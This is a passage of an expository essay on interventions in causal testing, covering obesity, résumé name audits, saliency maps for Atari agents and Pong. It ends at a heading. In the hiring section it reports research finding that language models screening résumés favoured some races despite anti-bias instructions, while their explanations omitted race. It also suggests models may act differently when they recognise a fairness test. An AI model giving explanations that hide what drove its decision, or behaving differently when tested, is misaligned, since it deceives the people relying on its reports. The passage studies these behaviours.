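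Ordinary data can sometimes expose the ambiguity. In the original example, the probabilities imply that among people with medium cholesterol, the risk of heart disease is 0.36 for those with Disease 1 and 0.77 for those without. A researcher who had never heard of HDL could see from this difference that "medium" covers people in different conditions. In the revised example, the risk is 0.3 in both groups, so this comparison would not reveal the ambiguity.

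### Does obesity have an effect of its own?

In 2008, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman of Harvard's School of Public Health criticised studies that estimate how obesity affects mortality. These studies compare people by body mass index (weight divided by height squared) without specifying how anyone's index would change. A person might reach the same index through diet or through exercise, but have a different chance of dying depending on which they used. Hernán and Taubman concluded that the studies fail a condition for meaningful causal inference.

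A reading group's notes on *Paper 1* describe two unattractive ways to handle an index that can be changed in more than one way. The analyst can assume that every way of changing it has the same effect, but that assumption is unlikely to be true. Or the analyst can imagine a mixed intervention that reproduces the causes of normal weight in their existing proportions, which is unlikely to be feasible. The 0.61 in the cholesterol example corresponds to a mixed intervention of this kind, which gives 27% of patients high HDL and 73% high LDL.

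Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse a cause with the means of changing it. The operation do(obesity = x) makes a minimal change that leaves everything else alone. If exercise also strengthens the heart directly, that is an effect of exercise, not of obesity. Pearl compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre, which nobody can change without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas. It still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the ride.

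Pearl also argues that such effects are useful to know. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising more easily than they can stop people smoking, but researchers still want to know how smoking affects cancer. That effect is a stable biological fact, whereas the effect of advertising varies between cultures. If smoking had no effect on cancer, cigarette taxes could not reduce cancer by reducing smoking.

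Pearl's minimal change is a good answer to the complaint about side effects. Experimenters call an intervention with such side effects "fat-handed", and some edits to video games have the same fault. But the cholesterol example is ambiguous even without side effects. A perfect drug that affected only HDL and LDL could still produce a medium total in two ways, and Pearl's minimal change doesn't specify which.

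Pearl partly concedes this. He accepts that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which researchers should ideally describe with many factors. He also says that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", gives a range of results, not a single one. So Hernán and Taubman are right about body mass index if people with the same index can differ in ways that affect survival, such as how much of their weight is muscle. But a cause can still have a definite effect when nobody can change it cleanly, as Pearl argues, if researchers describe it precisely enough.

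How precisely an intervention must be specified depends on the effect in question, as Disease 1 shows. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* makes this part of a general criterion. An intervention is well-defined for a particular study if the effect of interest is determinate under some conceivable ideal intervention and researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. Dong doubts that anyone can make the criterion fully rigorous, because it depends on the study's purpose and the available data.

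### How possible an intervention must be

"Conceivable" is a weak requirement, which matters here because many probes of policies create states that can't occur. The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, defends an account of causation based on interventions. An intervention on X may change Y only through X, and must be independent of Y's other causes. It can be a natural event rather than a human action.

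Woodward also allows interventions that never happen, because otherwise something that nobody had ever altered could not be a cause. Some of these interventions may even be physically impossible. Dong describes Woodward's example of what would happen to the tides if the moon were twice as far away. Perhaps every physical process that could move the moon would also disturb the tides directly. We can still conceive of a change in the distance alone and use Newton's laws to calculate its effect.

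Marcellesi objects that the status of these merely possible interventions is a serious weakness in the account that is hard to repair. The objection is strongest where no known law determines what an intervention would do. Newtonian mechanics applies to a moon at any distance, but no comparable theory predicts what would happen to a person whose weight changed while everything else about them stayed the same.

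A trained network is more like the moon than the patient in this respect. A tester can feed it any input of the right format and read off the output, so "what would the policy do at (1,0)?" has a definite answer even if that combination of light and car can never occur. An impossible intervention on a policy can therefore be well-defined, although the tester may learn little from it about ordinary operation. By contrast, "make the car stand still" is possible but doesn't specify an input.

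Woodward's account also sets a standard for claims about such loosely described changes. On an interventionist reading, "if p or q were the case, r would be the case" is true only if r would follow from p and also from q. So a tester who claims that the driver would brake if the front car stood still is claiming that the driver would brake in both the braking-friend case and the pasted-image case. Trying both cases would be a better test than repeating either one many times.

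### What a name signals

Studies of hiring discrimination depend on a change of this kind. Researchers send employers résumés that are alike except for the name, which suggests a particular race or sex. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of Black Americans received about two-thirds as many callbacks as those with names typical of White Americans.

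Replacing "Todd" with "Tamika" on a résumé is a precise edit, and if the employer's decision changes, the name made the difference. Describing the edit as changing the applicant's race is much less precise, because an employer may infer other things from the name too. Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action counts as a manipulation of one variable depends on which other variables the model includes. The researchers have changed one variable if the model contains only names and callbacks, but they may have changed three if it also contains perceived class and age.

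Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured some of these inferences. Across five surveys, 11,530 people in the United States judged 1,000 combinations of first and last names. They tended to assume that people with typically Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with typically White names, and rated people with Hispanic names lower still.

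In one of the surveys, Crabtree and colleagues also stated the person's education. When respondents read that the person had a high school or state university degree, they still placed people with Black names in a lower class. An Ivy League degree made the gap much smaller but didn't eliminate it. So adding the same qualification to both résumés doesn't necessarily equalise perceived class. However, the surveys asked people directly about class, and an employer skimming résumés may never think about it.

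Names also suggest age. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) asked 830 people about 228 first names, including all 36 from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Respondents thought people with the Black names in that experiment were significantly younger than people with the White names. Some of the difference in callbacks might therefore reflect a preference for older applicants, though Johfre points out that the résumés contained other clues to age and that other studies have thoroughly documented racial discrimination in hiring.

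The evidence on class is more mixed. Johfre found that names signaled class only weakly, perhaps because her survey asked about the education of the person's parents. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola used an audit with many different names to test whether people were reacting to something other than race, and they defended the use of such names.

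Choosing better names is only a partial solution. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Jalen and Nia are examples of such names, unlike DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher who picks names that sound middle-class may therefore weaken the signal of race.

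Crabtree and colleagues don't think it's always a fault for a name to signal both race and class. If employers discriminate partly because they associate Black applicants with poverty, removing the class signal would remove part of the discrimination the researchers want to measure. A researcher who wants to know how real applicants called Tamika fare needs to keep both signals. Testing whether employers respond to race apart from class requires varying the two separately and assuming that perceived race doesn't cause perceptions of class.

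### Language models as recruiters

Employers now use language models to screen résumés, and researchers have given models the same test. Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could nearly eliminate differences between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked whether such an instruction still works when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task.

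The researchers used about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and varied the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman. Eight models, including GPT-4o, two versions of Claude and several with public weights, decided whether to interview each candidate. The bare prompt contained little more than the task and the résumé. The detailed prompt added a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

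The table shows results for the seven models that answered only "Yes" or "No", calculated from the paper's data and averaged over the four instructions. The company is Meta, and a positive gap means the model accepted more Black candidates than White ones.

| Model | Race gap, bare prompt (percentage points) | Race gap, Meta prompt (percentage points) | Accepted, bare prompt | Accepted, Meta prompt |
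|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 12 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −1 | 10 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0 | 4 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0 | 2 | 95% | 80% |

The instructions appeared to work with the bare prompt, but with the Meta prompt they left gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the reverse racial gap among human employers. Most models also favoured women, though usually by less.

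Telling a model not to discriminate is also an ambiguous intervention, because the effect depends on the wording, and the wording that left the smaller gap differed between models. One version of the instruction warned of legal consequences and explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Another told the model to check for hidden assumptions. Mistral's gap was 4 points with the legal warning and 15 with the instruction about assumptions. Gemini's gap was 11 points with the legal warning, about twice its gap with the instruction about assumptions.

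Karvonen and Marks asked the models to explain their decisions, but keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the explanations. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name. In one pair with identical résumés, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing long experience and transferable skills, and rejected Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

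### Race, or something else in the name

The names could have signalled class or age to the models, as they do to people. In Johfre's survey, respondents guessed on average that a Tamika was 30.5 years old and a Todd 38.6. But the résumé in this pair listed jobs going back to 2001, so a name would add less information about age. Class is also an awkward explanation, because the models would have to prefer applicants who seem lower-class, which is possible if training taught them to favour people who seem disadvantaged.

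Karvonen and Marks also signalled race by removing the names and adding membership of a university's alumni group. They replaced the Black names with Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and the White names with Georgetown and Emory. With the Meta prompt, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the candidates from the historically Black institutions by about 8 points, and the two larger Gemma models favoured them by 2 or 3.

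The cholesterol trial lacked this kind of check. A university has its own associations, such as prestige, but they differ from those of a first name. Since changing the name and changing the university shift the decision in the same direction, race is the most likely common factor. For some models the two changes have effects of different sizes, so "the effect of race" still has no single value here.

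Karvonen and Marks regard another result as their strongest evidence. In a separate set of invented scenarios, they found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from White people. Neutralising it, along with a similar pattern for gender, almost removed the gap between universities. But some of those scenarios also used names to signal race, so the pattern may include class too. Changing a model's internal activity has its own difficulties as a test.

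### Which prompt matters

A gap between names under either prompt is enough to show that the function the model computes depends on the name. But an employer wants to know how the model behaves in ordinary use, and the detailed prompt is the better guide to that. In the earlier cases, the tester's change made the state strange. Here the name change is ordinary, but the bare prompt around it is strange because few employers would use it. The claim that "this model doesn't discriminate when told not to" may therefore be true for bare prompts but false in ordinary use.

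The detailed prompt isn't a real hiring process either. Karvonen and Marks note that it usually lacked a detailed job description. They call the added details realistic, but this doesn't establish that realism caused the gaps, because the details also made the prompt longer, named a famous company, and made the models much more selective.

Part of the effect probably comes from that higher standard. When a model accepts nearly everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between groups. Suppose that a Black name multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor in both prompts. With the Meta text, Mistral accepted 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black ones, which implies a factor of about 1.6. In the bare prompt, where it accepted 86% of White candidates, the same factor would produce a gap of 5 points, but the actual gap was 2. On this rough calculation, the higher standard accounts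 for more than half of the change in Mistral's gap, but not all of it.

Another experiment supports this. Karvonen and Marks kept the Meta text but asked three models to give brief reasons before answering. The models accepted 80% to 87% of candidates, with race gaps of 0 to 4 points, so the company text wasn't enough to produce a large gap in every format. When the models were also instructed to accept only candidates in about the top 10%, acceptance fell and the gaps rose to between 5 and 8 points. GPT-4o doesn't fit this pattern well, because its acceptance rate fell from 80% to 20% while its gap grew by only about 1 point.

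The top-10% instruction also shows why a competence check is useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted 62% of candidates, and Gemini 47%. Either these résumés were unusually strong or the models weren't applying the standard. An employer who could interview only 10 of 200 applicants would have to use a model differently, perhaps by asking it to rank them, and the gap might then be larger or smaller.

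Karvonen and Marks ruled out the explanation that passages about diversity on Meta's careers page had encouraged the models to favour Black candidates and women. When they deleted that part of the page, the gaps stayed about the same size. They didn't try padding the bare prompt with irrelevant text, so length remains a possible cause. Models may also recognise a bare prompt as a fairness test and behave accordingly.

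A tester can thus also make a prompt realistic in several ways. The most informative addition would be a bare prompt with the strict hiring standard and no company text. Karvonen and Marks report no results for this combination. If the gap appeared there, the standard would be enough to cause it. If it didn't, the company text would be a more likely cause, and a tester could then use a padded prompt to check whether the text's content or only its length was responsible.

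## Breakout and Amidar: masking pixels and changing the game

A tester can change the name on a résumé and still have an ordinary résumé. Such a clean change is harder to make for a policy that plays a video game, because its input is a grid of pixels and no single number represents the ball or an enemy. Testers have therefore often blurred or covered part of the picture.

### How a saliency map is made

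A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari games, old console games that researchers use as a standard test. They blurred one small patch of a frame, fed the altered frame to the agent, and measured how its output changed. If I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that peaks at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is:

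Φ = I·(1 − M) + A·M

The agent's network gives each possible action a number, and actions with higher numbers are more likely. The saliency of a patch is half the sum of the squared changes in these numbers. Greydanus and colleagues calculated saliency at every fifth pixel across and down, and made a separate map for the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward.

Earlier researchers had covered patches of an image with grey squares. Greydanus and colleagues object that a square adds its own colour and edges, which might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. They blur patches instead. Blurring the ball in the game Pong, for example, is supposed only to make the agent less sure where the ball is.

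But Pong never draws a blurred ball. The game's program tracks a state, which includes the ball's position and the score, and draws each frame from it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out that blurring and masking alter the picture after the program has drawn it, so the result matches no state of the game. They add that the network's function may not be "well-defined" for such images. The network still returns an output, but its training did not teach it how to respond to them, as with the blank symbols that Hase and colleagues discuss.

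Blurring can still reveal a cue that a policy relies on. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with "hint pixels" along the top that revealed an expert's next move, and trained control agents with random pixels there. Both kinds of agent played equally well and looked alike, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games tested. The researchers also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary video, 35% chose the control agent, compared with 58% after seeing the maps. This was an easy case, though, because the planted cue directly revealed the expert's move.

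### What researchers concluded from the maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents' behaviour. These papers made 46 such claims. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims (7%) came with any further experiment. In one of these experiments, researchers suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside it. The agent passed the pellet and kept to its usual moves.

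Atrey and colleagues divide the changes a tester can make into three classes.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stay the same | stay the same | adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | stay the same | mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | change | moving the player somewhere else |

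Which of the last two classes a change belongs to depends on the tester's question. Mirroring a scene preserves whether a wall has a gap, but not which side the gap is on. The classes also don't indicate whether the policy has encountered similar states, since a semantics-preserving change can still produce a state the policy never reached.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind the bricks and destroy many of them quickly. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, so people have inferred that agents aim at tunnels.

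Atrey and colleagues tested this with ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets a tester set the game's state directly. They slid the bricks sideways, mirrored them, and mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore it.

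A mirrored wall is a fair test because a player could knock out the same bricks on the other side. The result is good evidence against the idea that this agent responds to tunnels wherever they are, but it doesn't show that the agent ignores a tunnel in the usual place. In the altered games, Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency, which again meant altering pixels, and did not report whether the agent steered the ball towards the moved tunnel.

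### The score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game in which the player earns points by covering new segments of track while avoiding five enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Since the game runs the same way every time, the agent might have been using the score to find its place in a memorised route.

Atrey and colleagues manipulated the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 runs.

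| Manipulation | What the screen showed |
|---|---|
| Reset | score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Falling | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 less at every step |

All four score manipulations changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. Atrey and colleagues identify the reset and random scores as the ones that made play worse. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course under all four, so it was hard to tell from the maps which manipulations had made play worse.

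For maps made by masking whole objects, the four correlations between change in reward and change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The researchers call all but one of these insignificant in the main text, but the p-values in the appendix are very small for three of them. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because after an early death the researchers froze the reward and set saliency to zero.

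These tests raise the same doubt as blurring. In a normal game of Amidar, the score never falls or jumps at random, and it always matches the segments already covered. If the agent plays worse with a false score, it might have been relying on the score, or the unfamiliar screen might have disrupted it. Witty and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that such agents can be very fragile. When they filled in one segment of the board before the game began, their agent's reward fell to about a tenth, even though the player had less left to do. That agent used a different training algorithm, but if Atrey and colleagues' agent was similarly fragile, its worse play is only weak evidence that it relied on the score.

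The fixed and falling scores help somewhat. A fixed score is as useless as a random one for finding a place in a route, so an agent that needed the correct score should have got lost with either. If any strangeness were enough to disrupt the agent, the falling score should have done great harm, because it was wrong throughout and moved in a direction the agent had never seen. The pattern suggests that sudden jumps did much of the damage. But an agent with a memorised route might also do worse when random scores keep sending it to different points in the route than when a fixed score keeps it at one.

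The agent's moves would be more informative than its reward. If the agent uses the score to choose its moves, resetting the score to 0 should make it try its opening moves again. An agent that is merely confused by the change would be unlikely to do so. A tester could also put flickering digits in an unused corner of the screen to measure how much flickering alone hurts performance.

Only the score was changed, so the function the agent computes depends on those pixels. The experiment does not show that the agent uses the score to choose actions in ordinary play.

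### Enemies near and far

In the third test, Atrey and colleagues checked whether enemies become more salient as they approach. They report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. In their appendix, however, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer under the blurring method, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 over 1,000 frames of ordinary play.

When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, most of this relationship disappeared. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. The earlier relationship may have come from something else that varied with distance. But Amidar's enemies follow fixed tracks on a fixed timetable, so moving one can put it somewhere it could never be at that moment. Perhaps the agent responds to nearby enemies only in familiar places. A direct test would record whether the agent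 dodged nearby enemies.

### What masking does to image classifiers

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly masks can mislead. When the researchers blacked out small squares of photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", which reasonably describe a picture full of black squares. This happened even when they covered the least relevant squares first. They call this distortion *missingness bias*.

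Other fill colours gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. It also left some information in the image, because the researchers could still roughly recognise objects in fully blurred photographs. A blurred image can therefore look strange and still show the feature the blur was meant to hide.

The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a popular method, masks random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the network's predictions. Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations for the same photographs with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, these explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would. A common way to check an explanation is to cover the regions it ranks highest and measure how quickly the network's prediction changes. Random rankings did about as well as LIME's on this check.

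A vision transformer, which cuts an image into pieces and processes them as a set, gave much better results. The tester can leave some pieces out, and the network usually kept its answer even when large parts of the image were missing. The test state was still impossible, since no camera produces an image with absent pieces, but the results were better because the network could handle it.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that blacking out pixels can distort a transformer's predictions too. Their transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They correct the network's outputs z with a simple formula, Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the answer for a masked image matches the answer for the whole image. This often worked as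 well as retraining the network. However, the fitting favours the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour and the answer should change.

### Retraining on masked images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are masked comes from the images being unfamiliar to the network. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from the standard ImageNet collection with the average colour. A network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on the masked photographs reached 63.53%, which shows that the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information and that the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

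Remove-and-retrain is a test for saliency maps. It replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest in each image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Several popular kinds of map did no better than a random ranking.

As with Hase and colleagues' retraining, the network under test is no longer the original one. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, it is much less safe to infer that the original network didn't use those pixels. Suppose a driving network relies only on the car in front, and a tester erases that car from every training image. A new network trained on those images can learn to use the traffic light and drive just as well. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the car was unimportant to the original network.

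Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem of redundant inputs and suggest removing more of them until accuracy drops sharply. That can show that the light and the car are interchangeable, but not which one the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another flaw, a persistent bias in the scores related to how blurry the maps are.

Retraining is even less suitable for policies, because a new policy's actions also affect which states it encounters. One paper surveyed by Atrey and colleagues suggested training a Breakout agent without the score pixels. That would show whether an agent can manage without the score, but not whether the existing agent uses it.

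### Generating whole frames

Researchers still delete objects from game frames. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) erases the most important regions of frames from Seaquest, a submarine game, and reports, for example, that the submarine stops moving up when a diver disappears. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) already warned in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* that replacing or filling in regions easily breaks a game's rules. They instead trained a second network to draw a complete new frame.

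*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) developed the method further. One network compresses a frame into 16 numbers that contain as little information as possible about the agent's action. A generator learns to rebuild the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. To explain a decision, the system finds a small change to the agent's internal state that would make the agent prefer another action. The generator then draws a frame to match the new probabilities.

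The researchers tested this on an agent with a known flaw. They hid the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent throughout its training, and it still scored about as well as a normal agent. Sixty people then tried to tell the two agents apart, first from video and then with explanations. Half saw generated frames, and the others saw real frames, chosen from 25 million, in which the agent was in a similar internal state but acted differently.

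| | Generated frames | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent from video | 57% | 63% |
| Picked it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the hidden ship after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

The generated frames were more useful even though people in a separate study rated them less realistic, at 4.0 out of 6 compared with 4.97 for real frames. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, so it was hard to see which difference mattered. In the generated frames for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, which revealed the flaw. However, the researchers used a different generator setting for that agent to make the changes more visible, so the comparison between agents was not perfectly even.

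Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed the frames from Olson and colleagues' method back to five agents, including the two Space Invaders agents, to check whether each frame produced the intended action. Only 17% to 28% did. This is a serious weakness, because each frame is supposed to show what would change the agent's action. The check may have been too harsh, though, because the agents normally see four successive frames and Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of one, so nothing on the screen was moving.

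People could apparently identify the hidden ship from frames that mostly did not change the agent's action. Huber and colleagues suggest that the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged. The generator had learned from recorded play that the ship's position was unrelated to the flawed agent's choices. That was enough to find this flaw, but predicting what the agent would do in a new state would be a stronger result.

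Their own method trains a generator to produce frames that look real, lead to the chosen action and differ little from the original. Its frames led to the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases. They also trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and asked people which objects mattered most to each. People scored an average of 0.8 out of three without generated frames, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with the new one. Neither method helped people choose the better agent for a given goal, such as surviving longer.

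Even these generators sometimes produce impossible scenes. Olson and colleagues show a Seaquest frame with two submarines, although the generator's training frames never contained more than one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a frame made with their method in which Ms Pac-Man is missing, and *SAFE-RL* (2024) reports that both methods often produce implausible or meaningless images.

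### When realism restores the correlation

A better generator would produce fewer impossible scenes, but it could also make the test less useful. If the light and the front car agree in every recorded frame, a frame in which they disagree looks unrealistic. A generator trained for realism will therefore tend to change both together, which restores the correlation the tester wanted to break.

GANterfactual-RL has the same limitation as conditional Shapley values because it learns only from recorded frames and the actions the policy chose in them. It will therefore generate the same kinds of frames for a policy that relies on the light as for one that relies on the car, apart from chance differences. Checking that the frames produce the intended action wouldn't distinguish the policies, because changing both cues changes both policies' actions. Olson and colleagues' system also uses the policy's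 internal activity, which could differ between the two, but its generator still learns from recorded play what frames to generate.

The hidden ship was an easier case because finding it did not require separating two cues that always change together. Amidar's score would be harder to isolate. A realistic generator asked for a frame in which the agent turns left would probably redraw both the score and the covered segments, so a viewer couldn't tell which of them mattered. Both teams added variety by making the agent act at random a fifth of the time while recording, but no move in Amidar can produce a mismatch between the score and the board.

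With a tool like ToyBox, a tester can instead set the missing combination in the game's state and let the game draw it. Every object then looks normal and only the combination is new, though the tester still needs a competence check.

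## Pong: hiding the opponent's paddle and freezing it

Researchers have separated two cues in Pong by changing the game. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so the final score (the player's points minus the opponent's) ranges from −21 to 21.

The game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so a policy could line up its own paddle with either the ball or the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions in every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The opponent's paddle may even be the more dependable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

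The positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle probably agree a little less when a good agent plays, because it wins points by sending the ball where that paddle isn't. But the ball is then moving away from the agent, so those frames matter little for where its own paddle should go next.

### Two altered games

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Pong and then tested them on two altered versions. In *NoEnemy*, the opponent still plays but is invisible, so the ball appears to bounce back off nothing. The original game never produces such a state during a rally.

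In *LazyEnemy*, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back. Each frame contains only ordinary objects, and a human opponent could easily play this way. The built-in opponent never does, so an agent trained against it has not reached these states. They are impossible only if the opponent's program counts as part of the game's rules.

The researchers compared two kinds of agent. One was a convolutional network that received the screen's pixels. The other, which they call a SCoBot, received a list of objects and their positions, calculated relations such as the distance between two objects, and chose its move with a decision tree. They also built a "guided" SCoBot for Pong by deleting the opponent from its list. The paper shows the results for the altered games only in a chart, without the scores.

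| Agent | Score on ordinary Pong | Result with the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBot | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent's position | 17.5 | still able to play |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports scores against the frozen opponent for another set of pixel networks. Networks trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent. Random play scored −20.1 against the frozen opponent.

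An average score of −12.6 corresponds to losing about 21 to 8, whereas a random player wins about one point. The HackAtari paper describes agents in these tests as incapable of catching the ball. That description is too strong for the frozen-opponent test, where the agents still returned some balls well enough to score.

### Where the agent's paddle should go

Freezing the opponent's paddle lowered the agents' scores by nearly 29 points, so the function they compute almost certainly depends on that paddle. As with the false scores in Amidar, the loss has two possible explanations. In ordinary play, the agents may line up with the opponent's paddle, so the frozen paddle sent them to the wrong place. Or they may normally follow the ball, and a paddle that behaved in a way they had never seen disrupted them.

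The two explanations predict different movements. Suppose the opponent hits the ball near the top of the screen and freezes, while the ball travels towards the bottom. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle should wait near the top and miss by a wide margin. It should still return a ball that comes straight across, because it arrives at the height where the opponent stopped. An agent that follows the ball but is disrupted by the unfamiliar freeze might jitter, react late or get stuck in a corner, but its paddle shouldn't tend to be near the frozen paddle's height when it misses.

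A tester could check this by recording three heights whenever the ball reaches the agent's side, and fitting the formula

agent's height = a × ball's height + b × opponent's height + constant.

An agent that follows only the ball would give a near 1 and b near 0, and one that follows only the opponent's paddle would give the reverse. A mixed policy would fall in between. The fit would be nearly useless on ordinary Pong, where the ball and paddle heights rise and fall together, but they vary separately when the opponent is frozen. If neither height predicted the agent's position, the tester would have good reason to suspect a breakdown.

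Both 2024 papers report scores for these tests but no measurements of this kind. The eight or so points that the agents still won don't show whether they followed the paddle or the ball, since a paddle-follower would win some points from straight balls and so would a ball-follower that was only partly confused.

Hiding the opponent's paddle is even less informative about the pixel network. A policy that lines up with the paddle has no target when it is missing, so assuming the agent relies on the paddle gives no definite prediction of where the agent will go. A policy that follows the ball but is easily disrupted by unfamiliar images could fail just as badly.

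### The decision tree and the rebuilt agents

The evidence about the SCoBot is much better, because people can read its rules. Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network to choose moves from the list of objects and relations, then copied its behaviour into a decision tree. They traced the tree's decision for one Pong state and found that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball's position. While trying to explain this odd rule, they discovered that the opponent tracks the ball.

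Since the tree itself plays the game, its rule is direct evidence of how that agent ordinarily plays. The agent's failure when the opponent is hidden is consistent with that rule. One state is a small sample, but this SCoBot very probably did rely on the opponent's paddle in ordinary play.

This doesn't show that the pixel network used the same rule. Like the copies of the lunar-landing policies, the tree may not even use the same cue as the small network it was copied from. Because the two cues agree so closely, a tiny difference in the data could determine which one the tree uses.

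Saliency maps of the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play. The maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle if the network used it. But they don't show whether the network used it to aim where the opponent can't reach, as a good player would, or to locate the ball. Attribution scores that split credit between correlated inputs have a similar weakness.

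The guided SCoBot shows that an agent that tracks the ball doesn't need the opponent's position to play Pong. Without that position, it scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, slightly more than the original SCoBot. It could also play when the opponent was hidden, so hiding the opponent doesn't make the game too hard to play. However, this agent never received the opponent's position in training, so hiding the opponent changed nothing in its input. Its success was almost guaranteed and is weak evidence about why the other agents failed. It is also a different policy from the one under test, like the classifiers that Hooker and colleagues retrained on masked photographs.

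A fairer comparison would use an agent that sees the opponent throughout training but has a stronger reason to follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained something close to this by adding a reward for keeping the agent's paddle near the ball's height. They intended the reward to speed up learning, since an agent playing at random goes about 2,200 steps between winning shots. They report that the resulting agents didn't rely on the opponent, but give no scores for them on the altered games. If those agents had the opponent among their inputs and still played well when it was hidden, the strangeness of the altered games would be a much weaker explanation on its own for the other failures.

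### Changing a game through its memory

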